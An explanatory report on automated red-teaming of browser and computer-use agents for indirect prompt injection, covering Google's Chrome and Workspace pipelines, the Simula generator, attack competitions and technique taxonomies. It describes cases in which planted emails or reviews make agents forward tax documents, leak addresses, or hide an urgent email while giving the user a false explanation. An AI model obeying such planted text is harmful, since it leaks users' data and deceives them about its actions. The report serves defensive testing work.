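# Automated red-teaming of browser and computer-use agents with language models that expand human-written attacks

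## Browser agents, planted instructions and why they are tested automatically

A browser agent is an AI model that carries out a task for its user by reading web pages, clicking, typing and calling tools. A computer-use agent works the same way across a whole desktop. Both read a lot of content that neither the user nor the developer wrote, such as web pages and emails. Anyone who can add text to that content can plant instructions in it to try to make the agent act against its user's wishes. This is called indirect prompt injection.

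Developers look for the weakness by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system, or one whose owner has offered it for testing, to find weak points before somebody else does. People first did this by hand. Google and OpenAI now give much of the work to large language models, the same kind of text-predicting program that drives the agents. In one approach, security researchers write a first set of attacks and a language model expands it into a much larger one.

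### How an agent comes to obey a web page

An agent works in a loop, which Google's developer guide *Computer use* describes step by step. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current screen. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The program performs the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the model proposes the next step. The loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. OpenAI describes its own computer-using agent similarly, as a cycle of perception, reasoning and action in which the model also considers past screenshots and actions.

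Some agents read the page's underlying code instead of a picture of it. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) surveyed the field in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* and found that this method was more common. The code can contain text that a person looking at the page would never see.

However the agent reads a page, the model receives the user's request and the page's contents together and uses both to choose the next action. The agent in Google's Chrome browser works this way. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) calls the agent's planning model "inherently vulnerable" to planted instructions because it uses page content to decide what to do next.

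OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's own browser, describes a hypothetical attack. A user asks the agent to go through the unread emails and summarize the key points. One of the emails comes from an attacker, and its text tries to get the agent to forward sensitive tax documents to an address the attacker controls. Once the agent reads that email, the attacker's text is part of the material the model uses to choose its next action. The model may just include the email in its summary, but if it treats the text as a request, the agent forwards the documents. The agent can normally send email, so this can happen without any software malfunctioning.

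*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a model can't simply check where an instruction came from. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection for good because a database handles commands and data differently, and the program can enforce the separation. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and an order and a quotation of an order are both text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

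Developers do try to add the missing boundary. They wrap text in markers that identify its source, such as the user or a tool, and train models to give some sources more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much these markers affect the way a model internally represents the source of text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each kind of marker and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. In a short conversation about gardening with correct markers, the classifiers gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With every marker removed, the figure was still 83%, so the model was evidently identifying the speaker by the style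 of the text.

Ye and colleagues also looked at 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers detected the least confusion about the source of the planted text to 70% where they detected the most. Measuring this confusion requires access to a model's internals, so it is easiest with openly released models and provides less direct evidence about the commercial agents that most people use.

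Even without a boundary between instructions and other text, training can make a model very good at ignoring planted text, and the best models of 2026 are far better at it than their predecessors. No attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Developers keep measuring this resistance because it is a matter of degree.

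### The outsider and the user

In the tax-document case, the victim is the user, who asked for nothing wrong. The literature separates this from cases where the user wants to cause harm. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on Google's Gemini models, calls a prompt injection direct when the user deliberately supplies the malicious input, and indirect when the instructions are in outside data that the model retrieves. It counts jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) as one type of direct injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal distinction to work from 2022 and 2023. Red-teaming with planted content tests attacks by outsiders, while separate tests exist for agents whose own users ask for harm.

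According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an outside attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, only the ability to put content somewhere the agent will look. But the attacker in the white paper by Shi and colleagues cannot write the user's request and does not know the private information in advance, so the planted text has to work on conversations its writer has never seen. The white paper treats text that does this as the most worrying kind, because one low-effort attack can then reach many users.

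Ordinary safety training does not solve this problem. A model that refuses to write racist abuse or explain how to make a weapon may still follow a planted instruction to forward the user's tax documents, because users make the same request for ordinary reasons, such as sending them to an accountant. The harm comes from who is asking, and the model is bad at working that out.

### What the testers count

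The target agent is the agent under test. The vector is the channel through which hostile content reaches it, such as the email in OpenAI's example, an advertisement or a user review. The technique is the way the planted text is built to influence the model, separate from the text's wording, its goal and where it appears. An attacker could reword the tax-document email without changing the technique, or use the same technique in a product review to target the user's bank account. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a catalogue that sorts 34 techniques, with 132 finer subdivisions, into six classes.

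A seed attack is one that people wrote or collected and that a language model uses to produce others. This process is called expansion, and each new attack is called a variant. A variant may use a new technique or only new wording, so the number of variants does not measure the number of new techniques.

Testers also distinguish static attacks, which they fix in advance, from adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the target's behavior. Expansion alone does not make an attack adaptive, so ten thousand model-written variants are still a static set if nobody revises them after seeing how the target responds.

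Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. Suppose testers try ten scenarios ten times each, and the attack works once in each of five scenarios. The attack succeeded in 5% of attempts but in 50% of scenarios. Shi and colleagues instead report the share of unseen, simulated conversations in which the single most successful planted text extracts the private information.

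The attempt budget, which is the number of tries an attacker gets at each scenario, matters just as much. VentureBeat cited figures from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. When the model worked through a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model. If every attempt in the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached about 86% after ten attempts. It was still below that after 200, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others.

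### Why developers automate

Developers most often cite speed as the reason for automating these tests. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls the manual search for weaknesses "slow and inefficient", especially while models change quickly. According to the white paper by Shi and colleagues, Google's testers found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand but then found it impossible to scale the work up, which they blame on the pace of model development and the randomness of the systems. Because of that randomness, the same email may fail against an agent on one run and succeed on the next, so one trial proves little. Testers also have to repeat all the trials for every new version of the model.

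Developers also harden a model by training it on attacks that worked against earlier versions, which takes many examples. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announces a model the company built to attack its own systems, human testers produce valuable examples but cannot supply the volume and diversity that training needs. Shi and colleagues add that hand-written attacks cover limited ground, and that a model trained on them may fail against attacks it has not seen, even in the same scenario.

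Attackers can also plant instructions in a great many places. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages, and calls the exposed surface "effectively unbounded". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that automated attacks let Google check its defenses against many more unusual cases than manual testing alone could cover.

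These are the companies' accounts of their own work, and neither Google DeepMind's post nor OpenAI's announcement includes a figure for the hours manual testing takes. The argument about volume holds up well without one, because nobody can write training data by hand as fast as a language model can generate it. The claim about coverage is harder to accept on trust, since a machine can produce many attacks that all do the same thing. Both companies still use human testers. Gavish puts them first among Google's sources of new attacks, and OpenAI says it will keep human and third-party red-teaming alongside automated testing.

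### Why a fixed list of attacks goes stale

A simpler form of automated testing runs the same few hundred good attacks against every new model and publishes the score, roughly as early benchmarks did, but the scores become harder to interpret once those attacks find their way into training. Parker reports that Google, for example, has used known attacks to teach Gemini not to fall for them. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that perceives a web page as outside data, and so ignores any orders in it, from one that has memorized what common attacks look like. Either can score well on the old list. Both would leave the documents alone when shown the tax-document email, so testers need an unfamiliar attack to tell them apart.

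Attackers have no reason to stick to the list of test cases either. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways, and a list of test cases has the same limitation.

A list of attacks can also become too easy for newer models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its latest model scored above 97% on several of the company's tests for indirect injection. A test on which nearly every attack fails can hardly show whether the next model is better. Damianakis and Psounis argue that as models get better at resisting attacks, a static benchmark increasingly measures how outdated its attacks are.

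Their other argument is that an incomplete list of techniques can make an agent look more robust than it is. For each class of technique, one can measure the share of scenarios in which the agent withstands the best attack of that class. The agent is only as robust as the lowest of those shares, because an attacker will use whatever works. If a list covers only three of six classes, the lowest share among those three may be higher than the lowest among all six, but it cannot be lower. Adaptive attackers, who do not depend on a list, have broken many defenses that looked strong against fixed attacks.

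A fixed set is still useful because it lets engineers compare an agent before and after a change, which they can't do with attacks that constantly change. Google uses its attacks for this purpose in both Chrome and Workspace, its suite of office software. It makes sense to keep the set and keep renewing it, and expanding new seeds is a way to do that with little effort.

### The process in order

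Researchers first write seed attacks or collect them from outside reports and reward programs, and record what each one does. A language model then expands this set by producing variants. In each trial, the target agent gets an ordinary task in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no real accounts or money, and encounters the hostile content while doing the task. Each trial is scored on whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the attack success rate is the share of trials in which it did.

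In the fifth stage, ranking, the team decides which weaknesses matter most, based on how many people an attack could reach and how lasting the damage would be. These priorities also affect the earlier stages, since a team that worries most about payments will write and test more attacks on payments. In the last stage, repair, developers retrain the model on the attacks that worked or change the safeguards around it. According to Gavish's description of the routine for Google Workspace, the team then runs the simulated attacks with and without the new defense and measures the repair by the difference in results.

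## How Google expands researchers' attacks for Chrome and Workspace

Google has described two systems that follow this process closely. One tests the agent in Chrome. Parker wrote about it in December 2025 and explained the defenses under test in detail. The other tests Gemini's features in Workspace apps such as Gmail and Docs. Gavish wrote about it in April 2026 and detailed what happens to an attack after somebody finds it. Both accounts come from the teams responsible for the products.

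### Chrome's malicious test sites

The Chrome system starts with a varied set of attacks that security researchers wrote, and language models expand it. The system then generates malicious websites in a sandbox, designed to draw the agent away from its task. Engineers use the attack success rate to judge whether a change to the agent or its safeguards helped. Parker mentions using this feedback to prevent regressions, where a change accidentally undoes earlier progress, and to decide what to improve. Because Chrome updates itself, a fix can reach users quickly.

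These tests are meant to check the planner together with several safeguards around it. The planner is the Gemini model that reads the page and proposes the next action. Google steers it to prioritize instructions from the user and the system over anything on the page.

The User Alignment Critic is a separate model built with Gemini that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives only a description of the action, not the raw web page, so a page can't plant instructions in it directly. Another safeguard limits the agent to origins (roughly, websites) relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, but Chrome launched with a simpler version that tracked only the second list. The browser also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a banking or medical site, signs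 in with a saved password, makes a payment or sends a message. While the planner works, a classifier checks every page for planted instructions and blocks actions that stem from flagged content.

An attack succeeds only if it gets past the classifier, the planner, the critic and the origin limits. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a review on the shop's page contains an instruction to send the user's address to another website. The classifier may flag the review. If it doesn't, the planner may still ignore the instruction. If the planner follows it, the critic may veto the action because it has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt, and the origin limits may keep the agent off the other website.

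A single success rate for the whole set can therefore hide a weakness in one safeguard. If a new version of the planner were easier to fool, the critic might catch the extra mistakes and the overall rate would barely change. Engineers would need a separate rate for each safeguard to notice. Parker does not say whether they collect these, whether the overall rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios, or how the system scores a run in which the agent stops to ask for permission. With a real user, the outcome of that run would depend on whether the user noticed something wrong.

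### One attack's path through Workspace

If an outside researcher discovers that an email like the one in OpenAI's tax-document example works against Gemini in Gmail, and reports it to Google's reward program, the report joins attacks from Google's human testers, its automated attack systems and public disclosures. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), outside researchers had already helped the company build a catalogue of such attacks, which it used to develop classifiers that filter malicious instructions out of emails and files.

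Google's staff first reproduce the attack to confirm that it works, then check whether the catalogue already contains it. Without this check, an attack that five people reported separately could get five times its share of the expanded data. If the attack is new, the staff record its technique and impact, and assign it to the people responsible for dealing with it. For the tax-document email, the impact would be the leak of private data, and the technique would be whatever made the text persuasive to the model. Gavish does not publish the list of categories.

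Google can make some fixes immediately by changing fixed rules, such as which links Gemini may show and which tools it may use one after another, because this requires no retraining. For an urgent threat, engineers can also block text that matches a particular pattern. David C's objection to filters applies to these blocks, but Gavish presents them as quick fixes until the slower defenses are ready.

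The team then uses Simula, Google's system for generating synthetic data, to turn the catalogued attack into variants. Google adds these variants to new training and validation sets, and to the data it uses to calculate how effective its defenses are.

Keeping the training and validation sets apart stops a classifier from scoring well just by memorizing its training examples. But if ten variants of the tax-document email go into training and ten more into validation, a classifier could still pass by learning to recognize that one attack in different words. The test would be harder if the team kept every variant of some seed attacks out of training and used them for validation. Gavish says the validation examples are held out, but doesn't say whether the team separates them by seed.

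Google also uses the variants to improve its defenses. Some of these defenses are language models that follow written instructions, which engineers revise until the defenses do better on agreed measures. Google also uses synthetic data to train Gemini to ignore planted commands.

Finally, the team simulates attacks against Workspace apps with and without the new defense, using the same standard set of test materials both times. This measures how much the new defense adds to the existing ones, which an overall success rate cannot do. For example, if 80 of 1,000 attacks succeeded without a new classifier and 20 succeeded with it, the classifier would have reduced the number of successful attacks by 60 beyond what the other defenses already stopped. (These numbers are invented, as Google gives none.) Because both runs use the same attacks, the comparison still works as the catalogue grows.

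Using Simula to supply variants for both training and testing is the weak point. If Simula tends to produce a certain kind of attack, a defense can become very good at stopping that kind and show a large improvement on the test, but it may improve much less against an attacker who works differently. New attacks reported by human testers and outside researchers reduce this risk somewhat because they do not come from Simula.

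### How Simula works

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) presents Simula as a general tool for subjects where real examples are scarce or private. It explains the tool using a dataset of stories about cats.

Simula starts with a written description of the dataset, a sample of existing data, or both. A language model identifies the main ways the items could differ. For a dataset of stories about cats, these might be the type of cat, the story's format and the intended audience. The model then divides each into a tree of increasingly narrow categories. Under "cat type", for example, one path runs from domestic cats to shorthairs to British shorthairs. At each branch, the model proposes several sets of subcategories, and a separate call to the model reviews them and adds, removes, merges or edits subcategories.

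Next, the system picks a combination of categories, such as house cat, poem and travel enthusiast. The model turns the combination into an instruction for a single item, in this case a haiku about a house cat that goes on an adventure. It can write several instructions for one combination for variety, and it makes a chosen share of the instructions more complex. After the model writes the haiku, a critic checks that it is a haiku, that the cat is a house cat and that there is an adventure. The system rejects or revises items that fail.

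Exam questions and other items with a right answer get an extra check, in which the critic considers separately whether the answer is correct and whether it is incorrect. Models tend to agree with whatever claim they are given, and asking both ways makes this easier to catch.

Researchers can also use the trees to measure what a dataset covers. If there are 200 possible combinations, a dataset of 100 items can include at most half of them, while a dataset of 800 can include each one four times. Davidson and colleagues calculate the share of categories at each level of a tree that appear at least once in a dataset, which shows where the gaps are.

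Simula's measure would count a category of attack as covered even if every example in it failed, whereas technique coverage counts a technique only when at least one attack using it has succeeded. A full set of categories is a good place to start testing, but testers can learn little from it about how many ways there are to break an agent.

Davidson and colleagues call Simula "seedless" because it can work from a description alone, and they contrast it with methods that need many examples. Workspace uses it to expand attacks already in the catalogue. This use is compatible with Simula's design, since it can also take a sample of existing data, but Gavish does not explain how the team supplies the attacks to it.

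### What the Simula experiments found

Simula's trees determine what it generates, so if a branch is missing, a whole family of items may never appear. To see how often branches are missing, Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's trees with six made by experts. Three of the six covered subjects where the categories are partly a matter of judgment: harmful online content, logical fallacies and the risks of language models. A catalogue of attack techniques is more like these than like the periodic table, which was also among the six.

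On these three subjects, Simula's trees included an average of 78% of the experts' categories, compared with 50% when the model expanded the tree without the rounds of proposals and criticism. Simula also found sensible categories that the experts' trees lacked, 94% as many as the experts had listed. A language model decided which categories matched and which were sensible, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

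The main experiments tested whether training on Simula's data could improve another model. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 512,000 items for each dataset, then trained a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, on them. They chose five existing tests covering cybersecurity knowledge, the classification of software flaws, law, school mathematics and general academic subjects. The complete version of Simula nearly always did best, and the simplest version improved least as the amount of data grew.

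In the test on software flaws, the small model's accuracy rose from 40% to 65% with more data, close to Gemini's 70%, but the gains leveled off at about 128,000 items. In mathematics, training on the more complex items gave 10% higher accuracy than training on the simpler ones, but in law, only the simpler items produced improvement as the dataset grew. Gemini answered just 57% of the law questions correctly, and the critic rejected 61% of the law items Gemini generated. Davidson and colleagues suspect that Gemini's weakness in law lowered the quality of the harder items.

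It is unclear how much of this applies to planted instructions, because none of the five tests involves them. The two cybersecurity tests measure a model's knowledge of threats and software flaws, using questions that have right answers. But whether a malicious email works depends on the agent that reads it. A critic can check that the email matches its description, but only a trial against the target can show whether it succeeds. Workspace runs such trials, and their results would be much better evidence about Simula's value for security than its scores in mathematics or law.

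The experiments differ from this use in other ways. Many browser agents look at screenshots, but the researchers worked only with text, although they expect the method to extend to other kinds of data. The version of Simula in the paper also does not revise its output based on how a target responds, so any attacks it produced would be static. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that someone with bad intentions could use the same fine control to produce harmful content.

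Google relies on Simula well beyond Workspace. In *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world*, Davidson and Harkous (2026) write that it supplies most of the synthetic data for Gemini's safety classifiers and contributed to scam detection for Android calls and spam filtering in Google Messages. They also mention enterprise security research in which Simula produces realistic attack scenarios. They do not report results for any of these uses, so the list is evidence that Google's teams find the tool practical, but of little else.

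### What the 75% increase means

Gavish reports that the Workspace process has "boosted synthetic data generation by 75%". This is the only figure in the account, and it does not measure safety.

The figure describes how much synthetic data Google produces, or possibly how fast. If it refers to the amount, a team that used to generate 1,000 examples in some period would now generate 1,750. If it refers to speed, the team could generate the original 1,000 in about 57% of the time. Gavish does not specify which, or give the starting level or the period of the increase.

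It does not show how many attacks succeed. The extra examples could make the defenses much stronger or hardly change them. Gavish says separately that training Gemini on such material has reduced the success rate of attacks without making the model less efficient at routine work, but gives no number for the reduction.

### How the two systems compare

| | Chrome, according to Parker | Workspace, according to Gavish |
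|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Attacks that security researchers wrote | A catalogue of attacks from human testers, automated systems, outside researchers and public disclosures |
| Method of expansion | Language models, with an unnamed technique that Google adapted for browser agents | Simula |
| Where the attacks run | Malicious websites in a sandbox | Simulations in apps such as Gmail and Docs |
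| Main comparison | Success rates as engineers make changes | Success with and without a particular defense |
| Use of the variants in training | Not stated | Classifiers and Gemini itself |

The Workspace account is more useful for understanding how an individual attack becomes test data, and it describes a better way to isolate the effect of one defense. Chrome's engineers may well do the same, since they could turn off the critic and rerun the attacks, but Parker does not describe it. Chrome's setup is closer to the situation that worries people about browser agents, in which the agent navigates, clicks and types on websites that strangers control. Parker also says the team prioritizes attacks with a wide reach or lasting consequences.

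Google has not disclosed how many seed attacks either system started with or how many variants it now has, so outsiders cannot tell how much the expansion adds. Neither account gives an attack success rate for the seeds or the variants. There are good reasons to keep the attacks private, but success rates alone would be of little use to an attacker, and Google published some for Gemini in the white paper by Shi and colleagues.

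It is also unclear how Google expands attacks for Chrome. Parker refers only to "a technique we adapted for browser agents", without identifying the original technique or how Google changed it. Google (2025) used the same words when it published the post on its security blog. Parker does not mention Simula, and Davidson and Harkous do not include Chrome's agent among its uses, so these sources do not establish that Simula is the technique.

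Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2*, an August 2026 Google post for business customers, that automated red-teaming systems continuously test Chrome against "synthetic threats". The post again describes the critic, the origin limits and the confirmations, but it does not name the technique, the success rate or the size of the attack set.

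## Where the human-written attacks come from

Seed attacks can come from a company's own testers, outside researchers, public disclosures and competitions. The people who write them have different knowledge and incentives, which affect what the attacks contain.

### Staff, bounty hunters and public reports

In-house testers know the product best. At Google, according to Gavish, specialized teams model their attacks on realistic users and then work with product teams on the fixes. Staff can also find out which safeguard stopped an attack, but outsiders often can't. Knowing how a defense works is probably a weakness too, since testers may concentrate on the flaws they already suspect.

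Bounties bring in outside researchers with different ideas. Google invites some of them to live hacking events, where they attack unreleased features. Parker writes that Google also pays up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the security boundaries of Chrome's agent.

Bounty rules influence which attacks researchers submit. When OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems in March, it excluded jailbreaks and accepted planted instructions only if they hijacked the agent at least 50% of the time. The threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would still succeed about 1,000 times if it reached 10,000 agents. Seeds from such a program will include few unreliable attacks, which may be the only kind that still work against a well-defended model.

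Google also looks for new attacks on social media, in blogs and in press releases. Many public reports concern real products, so testers can use them to check what they imagine against what has been found. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, examines 13 incidents disclosed from 2024 to 2026. One was EchoLeak, an email attack that could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. In many of the incidents, how the attacker delivered or hid the text mattered more than how the text was constructed. The set is small, leans toward systems connected to tools, and can't include attacks that nobody noticed or that victims kept quiet.

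### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Competitions produce attacks in much larger numbers. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes in a month-long contest to attack AI agents in spring 2025. The firm later ran a smaller contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, devoted to planted instructions. Anthropic proposed it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies helped design the scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, not counting exact duplicates, and 8,648 succeeded.

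The organizers wrote 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved agents that call tools, in areas such as shopping, finance and healthcare, and 15 involved coding agents. The other eight tested computer-use agents, which used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard to operate simple web pages such as booking systems and moderation dashboards. Four scenarios served as a pilot, so the main results cover the other 37.

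Each scenario began partway through a conversation between a user and an agent, with one slot for the participant's text. The slot might be the comment field of a product review, a code comment or an advertisement. Participants could read the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack works if the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

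The attack also had to stay hidden, so the agent's final reply could not reveal the planted instruction or the harmful action. In some scenarios the agent also had to give the user a false explanation. The organizers added this requirement because users tend to read only the final reply, and the full log of an agent's actions is too long to inspect in practice. In 32 scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. Two scenarios used only the language model, and seven used only the program, so a revealing reply would not have disqualified an attack in those seven.

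Requiring concealment lowered the scores considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed in only about half of those cases, so the final attack success rate was 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and only 24% of its harmful actions came with a reply that passed. Tests that don't check the reply will therefore give higher rates for the same models.

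Among the other models, 1.0% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool use, 3.1% on computer use and 2.5% on coding. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5, were most vulnerable in computer use, the setting closest to a browser agent's work. The attack success rate there was 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.9% in tool use, and 1.1% for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.6%.

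All of these models date from 2025, and the best current ones resist planted text far better. Most ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the organizers asked vendors to disable their extra filters. The organizers call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, partly because participants saw more than a real attacker normally would. That seems too strong, since successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, and more skilled attackers might have succeeded more often.

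The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for roughly 88% of the activity, so the collection may have much less variety than readers would expect from that many people.

### Which attacks carried over to other models

To test how far the attacks transferred between models, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. This selection is the competition's benchmark, IPI Arena. They ran it against all 13 models and two others, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that could not process images.

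The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Over the whole benchmark, attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

Each attack got only one run per model, and many failed when repeated against the model they had beaten, so the percentages are rough. But the asymmetry is too large for this noise to explain. For a team testing a strong model, an attack that has beaten another strong model is a much better seed than one that has beaten a weak model, but it is also much harder to find. In the benchmark, 44 attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5 and 344 from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

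The organizers released the test environment but only 95 of the attacks. All 95 had worked against Qwen, and none transferred to a closed model. Participating labs received the attacks on their own models and on openly released ones, and the UK and US government AI institutes received everything. Other researchers can request an evaluation on the full benchmark. Restricting the release is a sensible way to limit misuse, but it leaves outsiders with some of the weakest seeds in the collection. The organizers plan to repeat the competition quarterly with new scenarios.

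### LLMail-Inject, a fully public set

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose organizers released every attack. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant, using 208,095 distinct texts.

The organizers of this competition kept defenses switched on and told participants how the defenses worked. To succeed, an email had to get past them and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. In the hardest scenario, it also had to extract a financial figure from another email. Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the first phase succeeded at every step. For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked close copies of earlier attacks.

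Attacks from the competition still worked on models that participants had never faced. They succeeded about 23% of the time against GPT-5 and 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist planted instructions. Attacks in existing benchmarks had succeeded against SecAlign less than 5% of the time.

The set's main weakness is that nearly every attack has the same goal, sending an email. To test whether the attacks could be adapted to other goals, Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model rewrite successful ones. The rewritten attacks got GPT-4o to upload a file without authorization 28% of the time and to delete a calendar entry 45% of the time, compared with 58% for the originals at their original task. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques drawn from the successful ones. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10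 against GPT-5.2.

### When people beat automated attacks

An earlier experiment gave a strong reason to rely on human writers. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents. An agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 13 of the tasks when asked directly, 21 under the best automated attack, and 63 when people rewrote the requests. Human rewrites also did best against the other seven models, although the margin against GPT-4o was only 98 to 94.

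The comparison was uneven because people rewrote the requests strategically, while each automated method attached one fixed string to all of them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more computing power might have improved the automated results. BrowserART also tests agents against users who want to cause harm, so it is only indirect evidence about planted instructions. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red have since become much stronger, so the comparison no longer reflects what they can do.

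### What makes a set useful as seeds

PIAtlas, the catalogue of techniques that AutoPI uses, lets researchers measure how varied a set of attacks is. Damianakis and Psounis identified six parts of a planted text that an attacker can change while still asking for the same thing, and made each one a class of techniques. They call the number provisional, but none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class.

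They then had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and a sample of 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject. Its labels closely matched those that one of the researchers independently assigned to 300 templates. Most attacks combine techniques, so one template can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Share of benchmark templates | Share of LLMail-Inject sample |
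|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text appears to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or situation the model is supposed to be in | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the model's response | 8% | 12% |

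Researchers commonly test defenses on the agent benchmarks AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn. Each contains only two to four of the six classes, counting a class when at least 5% of the templates use it. None of their templates uses scenario framing. ASB has 2,000 templates but only two classes, while a set of 20 templates from 2023 covers all six. BrowseSafe, which targets browser agents, contains five.

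Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defense favor the classes that benchmarks neglect. The figures for obfuscation strongly support this conclusion, but those for scenario framing count against it. Most attempts in LLMail-Inject also failed, so the table shows what people tried, which may differ from what worked. Still, a team that took its seeds only from the four agent benchmarks would start with no examples of scenario framing.

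Choosing seeds only for their success rate can also narrow the range of attack techniques. In their tests of AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis found that strong seeds led to successful attacks in fewer attempts, but those attacks covered fewer techniques.

Seeds also need a realistic place to appear. In the two harder levels of LLMail-Inject's first phase, the assistant searched a database of emails, and the attack reached the model only if the search returned it. A test that pastes hostile text straight into the model's input skips this retrieval step. Placement can affect which techniques work. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the three most successful strategies differed almost entirely between tool use, coding and computer use, so seeds that work well against a coding agent may work poorly against a browser agent.

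The goal should be easy to check, because expansion can produce more attacks than people can review. A program can confirm that an agent sent a certain message to a certain address, but it can't easily determine whether a social media post is defamatory, so Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the harmful tasks in BrowserART. When they checked its decisions by hand, they found both false positives and false negatives, though not enough to change their main conclusions.

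Near-duplicates are harder to remove than exact copies. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's organizers deleted identical attacks on the same model and scenario, but that check would miss a copy with one changed word. They later found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. The underlying attack is worth including among the seeds because it works so widely, but one copy is enough. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend keeping each team's attacks together when dividing their data into training and test sets, so near-duplicates don't end up in both.

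## How language models turn a few attacks into many

A language model can multiply a team's seed attacks in several ways. The simplest is to rewrite each seed many times without checking which versions work. A second is to search, trying each variant on the target and building on the ones that do well. A third is to lay out a grid of categories and have the model write an attack for every cell.

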